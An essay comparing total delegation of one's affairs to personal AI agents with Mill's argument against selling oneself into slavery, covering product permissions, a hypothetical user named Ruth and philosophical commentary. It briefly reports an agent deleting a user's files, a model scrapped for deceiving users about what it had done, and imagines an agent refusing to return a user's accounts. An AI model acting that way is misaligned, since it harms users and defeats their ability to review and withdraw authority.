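# Total delegation of one's affairs to AI agents and Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery

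## AI agents that run a person's affairs, and what total delegation means

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as answering mail, booking a flight or paying a bill, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. It works through accounts that the person connects to it. The person it acts for is the user, or the "principal" in the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. The company that builds and runs it is the provider. During 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released AI agents of this kind. The companies advertise most of these agents as "proactive", meaning that they look for useful things to do before anyone asks.

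Delegation to an AI agent can range from a single chore to total delegation, in which the user gives the agent authority over nearly all of their finances, communications and decisions, with discretion over how to use it and no fixed end. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to run their own lives, but held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Someone who passes every decision to an AI agent may seem to be doing the same, or may simply be getting very good help.

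Engineers use "autonomy" for a machine's capacity to work without supervision, though "independence" describes that well enough. In moral philosophy, autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgment and values. Total delegation might threaten the user's autonomy in this moral sense.

### Muse and its rivals

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, for everyone, including people with no technical experience. Most users can stay on the free tier. The two paid tiers cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. OpenClaw had started the craze for personal AI assistants in January, with people installing a team of AI agents on their desktop computers, giving them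 goals and letting them run, according to PCWorld's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT are done waiting for your prompts* (2026). Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted about an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email.

Muse applies the same idea but runs on Meta's computers and adds checks. It can connect to a user's email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. The user chooses which of these to connect and what Muse may do in each, such as only reading email or also sending it.

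Suppose a user wants to sell a car, which is one of Meta's own examples. She tells Muse so by text message, in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. Muse draws up a plan, opens a browser on a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud that serves her alone), fills in forms and negotiates for her. The work continues if she closes the app. Whenever Muse tries to send something out to the internet, a separate program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to her for approval. Sentinel first checks whether an existing policy authorizes the action, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta's *Introducing Muse* lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that need her approval. If she has to pay for something, such as the listing, a payment service generates a one-time card number, so Muse never receives her real one. She can read an audit trail, a record of everything Muse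 has done and plans to do, and she can change Muse's access or disconnect a service at any time.

It is a little unclear how often she would be asked for approval. Meta says that emails and purchases require approval as a rule, but Axios reports that lower-risk tasks go ahead without a new request once the user has authorized them. It also reports that a permission can cover a single transaction, a task, a whole service or a period of time. Two people with the same product could therefore interact with it quite different amounts.

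OpenAI's equivalent is the "dot", which it introduced on September 29 for paying ChatGPT users. Early coverage, such as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, described a workplace tool that schedules meetings, makes travel arrangements and debugs computer systems. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (Newsroom America, 2026), a dot that the journalist Casey Newton tried declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped fill in an insurance form, for which it found the lease and checked budget documents. By December OpenAI was selling dots for home life too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match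 policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases are more strictly controlled. A dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, available so far to some American subscribers, but the user must first review the merchant, the items and the total, and then authorize the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's release notes for November 2026.

Google's Gemini Spark emphasizes scheduling more. A user can tie a task to a time or an event, such as proposing a new itinerary when a flight is delayed, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says it works even while the user sleeps. Spark asks for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, buys things or submits web forms. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling anything sensitive, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop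 a mistake, and it calls the user's active supervision the most important protection.

Anthropic was the last of the four, opening a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a product for office work. Two weeks later, Anthropic began letting American subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) present this as a way to see balances and ask questions about one's money, which is far less than letting Claude move it.

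### Six questions that define total delegation

All delegation to an AI agent hands over some discretion. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task, and they argue that discretion over the manner unavoidably goes with it. People give instructions in loose, ordinary language. The AI agent has to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide what to report back. So discretion by itself cannot mark out total delegation, and it takes six questions to place an arrangement:

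1. How many areas of life does the authority cover?
2. How much discretion does the AI agent have? It might only propose, or act within limits, or act on its own assessment of what is best.
3. Does the user review what it does, either beforehand or afterwards?
4. How long does the authority last: one task, one month, or until further notice?
5. Can the user withdraw it?
6. Who sets the goals?

A delegation is total when it covers nearly everything, leaves the AI agent to decide how to act and has no fixed end. How worrying a total delegation is depends heavily on review and withdrawal, which are not part of the definition but distinguish the three forms that Ruth's case illustrates below. How far the user sets the goals is a matter of degree, and the AI agent chooses more of them when the instructions are vaguer. A user who asks for a cheaper internet plan has set the goal herself, while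 one who says "look after my money" has set it only in outline, and the AI agent must work out whether that means paying down the mortgage or saving for a long trip.

### How close today's products come

On their default settings, none of these products amounts to total delegation. The user decides which accounts to connect and can cut the AI agent off, and the agent asks before most steps that spend money or speak in the user's name. The products already come close to total delegation in duration. A Spark schedule recurs until someone pauses it, and OpenAI advertises dots as able to take on "ongoing responsibilities".

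The range of affairs that AI can handle is also growing quickly. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, has separate entries for connecting financial accounts, for health, for purchases and for scheduled tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to go much further. In an essay reported in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he describes an AI agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans the recipes he bakes with his daughter. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, objected that this would "delegate things that other people savor".

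A user who finds the approval requests tiresome can switch many of them off. ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps range from "Always ask", through settings that allow only reading or low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the last setting as carrying elevated risk. It is not in the standard account-wide menu, so a user has to select it separately for each app that offers it. Some approval prompts also include an "Always allow" button, which ends the prompts for that account's supported actions. Claude's browser extension has a similar standing permission for a whole website, but according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, Claude will still ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The broadest permission is probably "Full access" in the ChatGPT desktop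 app, which the user has to enable in the settings and then select. According to OpenAI's *Permission modes*, ChatGPT can then edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, all without approval.

Someone who connected every account, chose the loosest permission for each and left scheduled tasks running would come close to total delegation in coverage, discretion and duration. She would still have to complete a few checks herself, such as the face scan before a Wallet purchase.

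People may hand over more through habit than through the settings they choose. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, has been testing Muse, dots and Duet on his own email. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), he says he kept checking his inbox at first because he did not trust the AI agents to flag what mattered. After a few months he was "okay with giving up the controls", and he now relies on them to tell him which messages need an answer. He still rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. He is only one enthusiast with one inbox, and he has kept control of the part he cares about most. But he stopped checking without deciding to on any particular day, and the same could happen with bank payments or medical appointments. A user can also leave every approval request switched on and tap "yes" without reading, a risk that Meta's executives themselves raised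 with Axios.

Review also depends on an honest record, because even a user who reads the log every week can review very little if the log is false. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, as Newsroom America reports. OpenAI runs dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

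None of the settings these companies describe lets a user prevent herself from withdrawing. If she told Muse to ignore any later attempt to stop it, she could still disconnect her accounts, because that control does not depend on Muse's cooperation. To lock herself out, she would have to set up her own system, perhaps by running an open-source AI agent on a machine she cannot easily reach and letting it change her passwords and recovery details. Doing this with today's tools would be strange but not technically difficult.

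### Ruth's three arrangements

Ruth, an invented user, is a sixty-one-year-old freelance translator who lives alone. She gives an AI agent access to her two bank accounts, credit card, email, and work and personal calendar. She tells it to pay what needs paying, answer people, keep her week in order, use its own judgment, and carry on until further notice. This is total delegation in each of the three arrangements she might make.

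In the reviewed arrangement, Ruth goes through the week's payments and the mail sent in her name every Sunday evening. One Sunday she finds that the AI agent has turned down a cousin's invitation because it fell the day before a deadline. She writes to the cousin herself and tells the agent to put family first in future. She also knows roughly how much she has in the bank and how to switch the agent off, and would do so if the log began to look odd.

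In the unreviewed arrangement, the AI agent has the same powers as in the reviewed one, but Ruth never checks what it does. The bills get paid, the clients seem content, and after two years she could not say which company insures her flat or when she last wrote to her cousin. Nobody has taken away anything she had in the reviewed arrangement. She could still switch the agent off at any time, if it occurred to her, and a provider could not tell the two arrangements apart by comparing account permissions.

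Ruth chooses the locked arrangement because she distrusts her own judgment. She has twice sold her investments in a panic when markets fell, and she has a history of dropping sensible plans after a bad week. In March, she tells the AI agent to assume that any later attempt to withdraw its authority comes from another bad week, and to ignore it. She also hands over her passwords and recovery codes so that she can't override the instruction. In October, after a calm summer and for reasons she has thought through, she asks for her accounts back. The AI agent follows the March instruction and refuses. She can still read the log, but she can no longer act on what she finds there.

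## Mill's argument that no one can sell himself into slavery

Whichever arrangement Ruth chooses, she is the person most likely to suffer if it goes badly. Mill's general rule in *On Liberty* was that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers call this the liberty principle. It excludes paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Other people may therefore advise Ruth, argue with her or keep away from her, but they may not compel her for her own good.

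Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of reason behind Mill's rule against interference. The first is practical: people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about how their lives go, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly. Dworkin points out that the practical reason supports only a presumption against interfering, because outsiders are sometimes right. Mill needs the second reason to justify an absolute ban.

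Mill's example of a man stepping onto an unsafe bridge shows how strictly he meant the rule. If there is no time to warn the man, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by may only warn him, and the man decides whether crossing is worth it. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious and people too agitated or absorbed to think. He also makes an exception for slavery and would not let a man sell himself as a slave, although the man may know perfectly well what he is agreeing to and the rule would therefore seem to allow it.

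### The argument step by step

The passage comes in the middle of a discussion of contracts. Adults who are free to run their own affairs are also free, Mill says, to make agreements about the affairs they share. Since people change their minds, they need some way to bind themselves, and as a rule they should keep their word. But he observes that the law sometimes releases people from agreements that would injure them, and his extreme example is the man who sells himself as a slave. The argument that follows is only a few sentences long:

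1. We leave a person's voluntary acts alone, unless others would suffer, out of "consideration for his liberty".
2. His choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or "at the least endurable". In general, he does best if we let him pursue his good in his own way.
3. A man who sells himself as a slave uses his liberty once and gives up "any future use of it".
4. He therefore defeats the very purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself as he liked.
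5. From then on, his being a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him. Only "his voluntarily remaining in it" could provide that evidence, and he is not free to leave.
6. So respect for freedom does not oblige us to uphold the sale.

Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require a man to be "free not to be free". He adds, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", where "alienate" means to transfer to someone else.

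Steps 2 and 5 are about evidence. Suppose a man takes a job on a trawler, and his friends think he is mad because the work is cold, dangerous and badly paid. He comes back for a second voyage and a third, though he could have stayed ashore, so his friends have some reason to believe that the job suits him better than his alternatives. If the captain owned him, they could learn nothing about this from his return. Their only evidence would be his original agreement, which he signed before he knew what life on the boat was like.

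Mill had made much the same point in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says that individuals are usually the best judges of their own interests, but that this presumption fails when someone tries to "decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time. Mill thinks we have much less reason to trust a judgment that a person forms beforehand, and may not reverse "even after experience has condemned it", than one that rests on present personal experience.

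Steps 3 and 4 do not depend on evidence in this way. Even if we knew that slavery would suit the man for the rest of his life, he would still have given up, in a single act, the liberty that was our reason for not interfering. Mill does not separate the two arguments or say which matters more.

Mill's closing line does not settle the question. Dworkin accuses him of fudging the meaning of "freedom" there, and the complaint seems fair. A man can freely sign a contract that makes him a slave, just as he can be sober when he decides to get drunk.

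### A void contract, and no punishment for the seller

Mill's conclusion is fairly narrow. A contract to sell oneself into slavery is "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion". If the slave leaves, the master cannot have the police bring him back, and the neighbors should not shame him for breaking a promise. Mill does not say that anyone should punish the man for selling himself, or propose to stop him from serving the same master, obediently and without pay, until he dies.

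The economist Mauricio Pérez Salazar emphasizes this wording in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*. He compares the slavery contract to a gambling debt, which courts may refuse to collect even where gambling is legal. He suggests that the long debate over Mill's paternalism may have been about the wrong question. On his account, the right question is whether society must enforce the property right that the contract creates, and Mill thought society had its own reasons to refuse. In the *Principles*, Mill says that courts decline to enforce some promises because of the promiser's interest and others because of "the general policy of the state". Slavery also corrupts masters, and Pérez Salazar adds that it distorts the market for free labor.

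He is right that refusing to help a master recover a slave is milder than forbidding anyone to become one. But the refusal still leaves the seller unable to make a promise that a buyer will rely on. A court that refuses for the seller's own good is acting paternalistically, though gently. And in *On Liberty*, at least, Mill introduces the slavery contract as an example of an agreement that injures the person who makes it.

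Mill did not always think it enough to make such contracts void. In an 1871 letter that Pérez Salazar quotes, he called the obligations under "coolie" contracts a form of slavery. Under these contracts, Chinese and Indian laborers bound themselves to work abroad for a fixed term. People kept making the contracts even though they were legally invalid, so he favored making it a crime to enter into them. He seems to have had the importers of labor mainly in mind, since he called for laws against "introducing" workers on such terms. The contracts ended after some years, so his objection to servitude did not depend entirely on its being permanent.

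In Britain in 1859, a man selling himself into slavery was a hypothetical case. Free people had sometimes sold themselves in the ancient world, until the Roman emperor Diocletian prohibited it. Modern slaves, however, had been kidnapped or born into slavery, and the British Empire had abolished slavery two decades earlier. Mill used the example because an extreme case makes the reasons easy to see, and he wrote that these reasons are "evidently of far wider application".

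Mill immediately added that "the necessities of life" everywhere limit how far these reasons apply. To get by, people must keep accepting restrictions on their freedom, though they need not give it up altogether. A nurse who signs up for a year of night shifts, for example, has accepted a restriction. Mill thought that nearly all engagements, apart from those about money, should leave some room to withdraw, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal for time limits on personal services. But he did not say how much restriction amounts to giving up one's freedom, and applying the argument to anything milder than slavery would require such a measure.

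### What makes the sale wrong

These few sentences have produced a large literature, including David Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), an article on the slavery contract. Most commentators share Mill's conclusion but disagree about what supports it.

Dworkin thinks the point about evidence is partly mistaken. He accepts that a slave's later conduct does not show what suits him. But a rule against slavery contracts limits the choice a man makes while he is still free, and he may be right that the contract serves his interests. Dworkin therefore bases the exception on the future choices that the slave loses. From this he draws the principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves "a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned. He calls the principle very narrow, but he also defends some interference with other dangerous decisions that are hard to undo. For suicide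 he suggests an enforced waiting period, since people often decide on it in a passing state of fear or depression, and he sees no case for an absolute ban.

He does not object to every arrangement that closes off later choices. Odysseus knew that the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him. Dworkin thinks the crew had good grounds to refuse when Odysseus asked to be released, because he had wanted to guard against exactly this change of mind. Odysseus also gave up very little. He was tied up for one short stretch of sea, to protect him from one temptation that he had correctly foreseen, and he got all his powers back afterwards.

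Dworkin's criticism of the point about evidence is weaker than it looks, because he considers only the day of the signing. A court would become involved later, when the slave has refused to go on and the master wants him back. By then the signature is old, and the man has tried slavery and rejected it. Mill's remarks in the *Principles* about irrevocable decisions apply well to this situation. If the problem is that the man's choice is out of date, a fairly simple remedy is to let him leave whenever he likes, so that his staying would again count as evidence.

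In *Mill on Liberty*, C. L. Ten (1980) focuses on the same moment but finds a different wrong in it. He imagines a man who sells himself into slavery and, after a few years, hates it. The work has damaged his health, and he refuses to obey. If the master sues and wins, officials will use force to help him harm someone who no longer consents. Refusing to enforce the contract would then prevent harm to others, which the liberty principle allows, so Mill would not need an exception to the principle.

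Ten concludes that people may remain slaves for life if they keep choosing to, because nobody is using force on them, and that courts should enforce a "slavery" contract that must be renewed often and limits what the master may demand without the slave's present consent. Ten's argument fits Mill's conclusion closely, since Mill wanted the contract void and proposed no penalty for the seller, but it fits his stated reasons less well, because he writes about the slave's own good and liberty and hardly mentions harm by the master. The argument may also count against enforcing ordinary contracts, since a borrower who no longer wants to repay also suffers when a loan is enforced against his present wishes. Ten replies that preventing harm is only one consideration, which we have to weigh against the disadvantages of interfering, and that the harm in perpetual slavery is grave enough to outweigh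 them.

One could go further and treat the unhappy slave as a different person from the man who signed. Ten discusses a version of this idea from D. H. Regan, who argues that a motorcyclist riding without a helmet may harm someone else, because an accident can change him so much that the victim counts as another person. Ten rejects it. People change in some respects while staying the same in others, so Regan would have to say that the victim both is and is not the man who chose to ride. It would also follow that the state could protect people from injuries but not from instant death, which leaves no later self to harm. Ten's own argument involves only one person, who has withdrawn his earlier consent.

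Other writers focus on what the slave loses as a person rather than on the moment of enforcement. Critics have accused Mill of professing utilitarianism, which judges actions and rules by how much well-being they produce, while treating autonomy as the greatest good in itself. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, replies that Mill is a consistent utilitarian and that this explains the slavery exception. On his reading, Mill connects autonomy with utility because, roughly, governing one's own life is part of living well. A comfortable slave with a lenient master would then still lack part of a good life. Fuchs also finds at least three senses of autonomy in Mill, so it may take some care to say exactly which one the slave has lost.

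Andrew Sneddon also puts autonomy first, and on that basis he criticizes Mill and Dworkin for putting freedom first. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery* (Sneddon 2001) distinguishes shallow autonomy from deep autonomy. Shallow autonomy concerns single choices, such as drinking a coffee that one wants and is content to want. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which means working out which desires are worth having and what kind of life to lead, and acting on the answers. Someone can exercise less shallow autonomy without losing deep autonomy. For example, a patient who lets her doctor direct her treatment makes fewer choices herself, but she may be governing her life quite well, because good health helps her carry out her plans. A man who sells himself into slavery exercises shallow autonomy in a single choice, but that choice surrenders his right to self-rule.

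Sneddon regards this as an injustice to oneself. On his view, the right to self-rule rests on a person's capacity for reflection, and the seller has the same capacity after he signs as he had before. It is doubtful that the seller therefore keeps the right, because consent often changes what others may do to us without changing our capacities. A boxer has the same body after he steps into the ring, but his opponent may now hit it. Sneddon would need a further reason why a person cannot give up self-rule by consent. His distinction is still useful, because it explains how someone can hand over a great many decisions without losing anything that matters.

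Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, begins by asking whether the consent is voluntary. According to Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg concluded that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Pérez Salazar, following Arneson's reading of Feinberg, writes that a choice is voluntary only if the chooser is competent and free from duress and subtler manipulation. The chooser must also not be acting out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the consequences, or in circumstances that temporarily distort his judgment.

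An official applying this test would have good reason to delay and question a man who came to register his own sale. Most such people would probably fail the test, but some might pass, and it gives no ground for stopping them. Mill describes the sale as voluntary throughout and never suggests that the seller is confused or under pressure. Feinberg may not have relied on consent alone, either. According to a chapter by the political theorist Frank Lovett, Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self* (1986) also argues that nobody's freedom should fall below some minimum, even by choice. On that argument, a man may not sell himself even if he passes every test of voluntariness.

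In "Mill on consensual domination", a chapter of *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), edited by Ten, Lovett himself argues that the amount of freedom a slave has left cannot explain what is wrong with selling oneself into slavery. He blames Mill's conception of freedom, on which people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. A kindly master might interfere very little, and a man with dismal alternatives might even gain freedom by becoming his slave, though he would still be a slave. Lovett concludes that the wrong is domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it.

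He finds support in Mill's later book *The Subjection of Women* (1869). In *On Liberty*, Mill had tolerated Mormon polygamy, much as he disliked it, because the wives consented, provided they were free to leave. Ten years later he no longer thought that consent and the freedom to leave were enough. English women chose to marry, but the law gave husbands nearly unchecked power over them, and with most careers closed to women, it was often reasonable to accept those terms. Mill wanted to keep marriage but give wives equal rights and open other work to women, so that no woman needed to accept a master in order to live decently.

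Mill also distrusted kindly masters from early on. In an 1845 review that Pérez Salazar discusses, he attacked the idea that the rich should take responsibility for supporting the poor, and pointed to Russian serfdom and West Indian slavery as cases where people had tried this. "With paternal care is connected paternal authority," he wrote. Lovett's account is a strained interpretation of the slavery passage, because Mill speaks there of what the slave does with his liberty and says nothing about the master's character or power. But it is probably the best of these accounts at explaining why slavery is bad even when it is comfortable.

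### The case for letting the contract stand

Ten calls Mill's argument "unclear" because people give up some freedom whenever they sign a binding contract, and Mill has no general objection to that. Mill does not even require them to get more freedom back than they give up. An employee can trade freedom for income, and the net loss of freedom may be well worth it. So Mill cannot object to the slave's contract merely because the slave gives up freedom. Ten's answer is that the contract is objectionable because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

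Lovett doubts that this is enough. Selling a painting is permanent, since the seller cannot demand it back. Having children is also permanent, and it takes up a great deal of freedom. Someone might have children, buy a large house for them, take a job with long hours to pay the mortgage, and buy expensive cars to get to the job. Each step would be reasonable, but he might end up with no more freedom from interference than a slave. If the total loss of freedom were what mattered, an official would have to check whether each new commitment left him with too little, and Mill would have hated that.

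A defender of Mill can reply that the overworked father, unlike a slave, can sell the house or change jobs. Although this would be hard, no one is entitled to stop him, and his carrying on is some evidence of what he prefers. He cannot give back the children, but his obligations to them are obligations to other people, which Mill treats separately from what a person owes to himself.

Richard Arneson, who defends Mill's ban on paternalism as absolute, raises a deeper difficulty by separating freedom from autonomy. He defines freedom as the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy, more narrowly than usual, as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the consequences. When officials overrule a person's choice in order to keep his options open, they may add to his freedom, but they take away his autonomy because they have made the decision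 for him.

This is a direct objection to Dworkin's principle, and anyone who accepts the objection has a reason to let some slavery contracts stand. Suppose a man's daughter will die without an operation that he cannot afford. A rich neighbor will pay for it in exchange for the father's service for life, but only if the courts will enforce the bargain. The father understands the terms and has thought about them for weeks. If the courts treat all such contracts as void, the neighbor won't pay, the daughter will die, and the father will keep all the future choices he would gladly have given up to save her.

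In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, and Lovett counts several other libertarians on the same side. This position rests on the idea that people own themselves and that owners may sell what they own. Mill's rule leaves people free to serve a master for as long as they are willing. But a libertarian can reply that the point of a contract is to bind people when they are no longer willing, and that nobody would lend money to a borrower who could cancel the debt by changing his mind.

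It is hard to see how Mill could avoid a bad result in this case. Ten's renewable contract would not save the daughter, since the neighbor wants a guarantee for life. Mill's approach to marriage suggests giving fathers other ways to pay for operations, which is good policy but would come too late for this father. The best answer is probably that courts cannot easily make a rule for him alone. If they enforced slavery contracts, most of the people they returned to their masters would have signed in desperation or ignorance and come to regret it bitterly. Because this argument rests on likely consequences, it cannot show that every such contract is bad for the person who signs.

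It also matters who would sign a slavery contract. Pérez Salazar reports Arneson's objection that Mill's anti-paternalism is unfair, because the freedom to make one's own mistakes mostly benefits capable people and harms the least able. Pérez Salazar replies on Mill's behalf that people learn from bad choices and so become more capable. This reply is reasonable for most choices, but someone who sells himself into slavery for life has no chance to use what he learns.

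### How the readings apply to other arrangements

Perpetual slavery has all these problems at once, so it makes little practical difference which one is considered the real wrong. A milder arrangement may have only some of them, so it matters a great deal which facts one checks.

| What makes the slavery contract wrong | What to look for in another arrangement | An arrangement that would cause little worry on this ground |
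|---|---|---|
| The slave loses his future choices | Which choices the person can no longer make, how important they are and how long the loss lasts | Odysseus ties himself to the mast for an hour |
| His staying is no longer evidence that the life suits him | Whether the person knows how things are going and could leave, so that staying tells us something | A deckhand keeps coming back to a harsh job he could quit |
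| Courts would help a master harm someone who now refuses | Whether anyone would hold the person to the arrangement after an objection | A servant stays for life with an employer who could never force a return |
| He loses self-rule, which is part of living well | Whether the person still decides what to aim for and considers whether life is going well | A patient leaves her treatment to a doctor and gets on with her plans |
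| He may not really have consented | Pressure, manipulation, ignorance or a passing state of mind when the person agreed | A calm, well-informed adult accepts severe terms |
| He is subject to a master's arbitrary power | Who could do as they please with the person, however well they behave at present | An employee has demanding duties, but the employer must also obey the contract |

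## How far total delegation resembles the slavery contract

Several writers have compared reliance on AI with slavery, though most have in mind machines far more capable than Muse or a dot. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) comes closest to describing total delegation. Krook imagines an AI system, much more intelligent than any human, that offers to relieve people of the fatigue of deciding what to eat, whom to date, what job to do and how to vote. They accept and become "happy slaves". Krook stipulates that the system acts in their best interests, so his objection does not depend on bad engineering. Once the system decides better than people do, they can keep making their own decisions and live worse, or submit to it "as something of a slave".

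The happy slave was originally a figure in proslavery propaganda. Writers such as George Fitzhugh claimed in the 1850s that the slaves of the American South were the happiest people in the world, and Northerners remarked on how cheerfully they sang in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Krook concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting a factual mistake about how slaves felt, and a user who seems delighted with her AI agent may really be delighted. Krook's better answer is that the user has stopped being the author of her own life, which could be true however she feels.

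Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, writes in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025) that AI is turning people into "enslaved masters", because they choose their goals but can no longer achieve them without it. He takes the idea from Alexandre Kojève's interpretation of Hegel, in which a master depends on his slave because the slave does all the work. Green also says that if we see people trying to sell themselves into slavery, we owe it to them to stop them. This goes further than Mill, who would only have refused to enforce the sale.

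In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would make slaves of us even if it were friendly. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. Like Lovett, he objects to domination, and he takes this objection from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

### The argument in Mill's terms

None of these arguments runs through the slavery contract as Mill's does. A critic of total delegation who wanted to use Mill's reasoning could put it like this:

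1. A person uses her liberty when she makes choices about her own affairs. Being entitled to make them is not enough.
2. Total delegation passes nearly all of those choices to an AI agent, with no fixed end.
3. From then on the AI agent makes the choices, and the user neither makes them nor corrects them.
4. She does not choose to continue the arrangement either, because it carries on without any decision from her.
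5. So, in a single act, the user gives up all later use of her liberty.

If the conclusion is true, Mill's reason for refusing to uphold the slave's contract applies to Ruth as well. "All" is a slight exaggeration, since she would still choose her own novels and lunch, but Mill's slave would also have kept a few small choices. The argument does not depend on a cruel master, an unhappy user or a badly designed AI agent, so most reassurances a provider could offer would not answer it.

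Premise 1, the philosophical one, relies on Mill's phrase about giving up "any future use" of liberty. One could object that Mill was worried about losing the power to choose, whether or not the person would have used it. Premises 3 and 4 are factual, and whether they are true depends on how the user has set up the delegation.

### The user in the master's place

| | The man who sells himself | The total delegator |
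|---|---|---|
| Whose goals the arrangement serves | The master's | The user's, as the AI agent interprets them |
| Who does the work | The slave | The AI agent |
| Who may give orders | The master | The user |
| What holds the arrangement in place | Courts, police and the master's violence | Convenience and habit, or a technical lock |
| Whether the person may leave | No | Yes, unless the user has locked herself out |
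| Whether staying is still a choice | No | Yes with regular review, doubtful without it, and no after a lock |

The user resembles the master, and the AI agent the slave, in that the user sets the goals and gives the orders while the agent does the work. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) makes this comparison explicit, with written principles for a subordinate AI agent based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". Under these principles, the agent "does not set its own goals or values" and follows those of a human supervisor.

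*Robot Rights?* (2020) argues against giving robots rights but also against treating them as slaves, and refers to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was in fact an actor. They hurt nobody, but the experience traumatized several of them. So how people treat a thing that cannot suffer may still matter, because of its effect on the people.

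The analogy has a serious problem, because Mill's slave loses control over what he does and the total delegator appears to keep it. The delegator no longer acts, but he may still direct everything done for him, whereas the slave acts all day at someone else's direction. Green would reply that a master who can do nothing for himself is a slave too, but this confuses dependence with subjection. A planter who could not saddle his own horse depended on his groom, but he still owned the groom and could sell him.

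Green's point about goals is stronger. He warns that recommendations, nudges and addictive design can shape what people want, so that neither their means nor their ends remain their own. Suppose Ruth tells her AI agent to look after her money, and it decides that she is saving for a smaller flat near the sea. After a year of reading its updates, she may believe that this was her own plan and have no other instructions to give, even though she still has the right to give them.

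### Whether slavery needs force

Mill's slave also cannot leave, because the law would send him back. Ordinary delegation to an AI agent involves no such force, so the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard would not count it as slavery. In a passage quoted in *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), he says that a laborer who willingly submits completely to a master is "not yet a slave", and becomes one only if he changes his mind and the master holds him by violence.

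Philosophers in the republican tradition, to which Pettit belongs, think that slavery does not require active force. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that a slave tends to fit his behavior to his master's interests because he expects the master to step in if he does not. The master therefore controls him without intervening. It is hard to find this kind of control between Ruth and an AI agent that she can switch off, because she has no reason to flatter it or to guess what will annoy it.

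Sparrow allows, following Pettit, that power over people is compatible with their freedom if they can contest its use and stop it, as citizens can overthrow a government. But his argument depends on the assumption that a superintelligent AI would defeat any attempt to limit it, so the argument does not apply to a product with a working "disconnect" button. It may apply better to the provider, which can alter the AI agent's behavior for millions of users at once, though any user can still leave.

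### Where the argument succeeds

The argument fails for the reviewed arrangement because premises 3 and 4 are false. Ruth corrects her AI agent, as she did over her cousin's invitation, and she could end the arrangement each Sunday. She knows roughly how things are going, so her decision to keep the arrangement is good evidence that it suits her, much like the deckhand's decision to sign on for another voyage.

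Ruth may even use her liberty more than before. Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people who face life's growing complexity without help can become overwhelmed and lose their agency. He sees a dilemma, since the AI systems that help them may also steer their choices. But if Ruth used to spend her Sundays hunting for a missing invoice and now spends them deciding whether to take on a long novel, she has probably gained.

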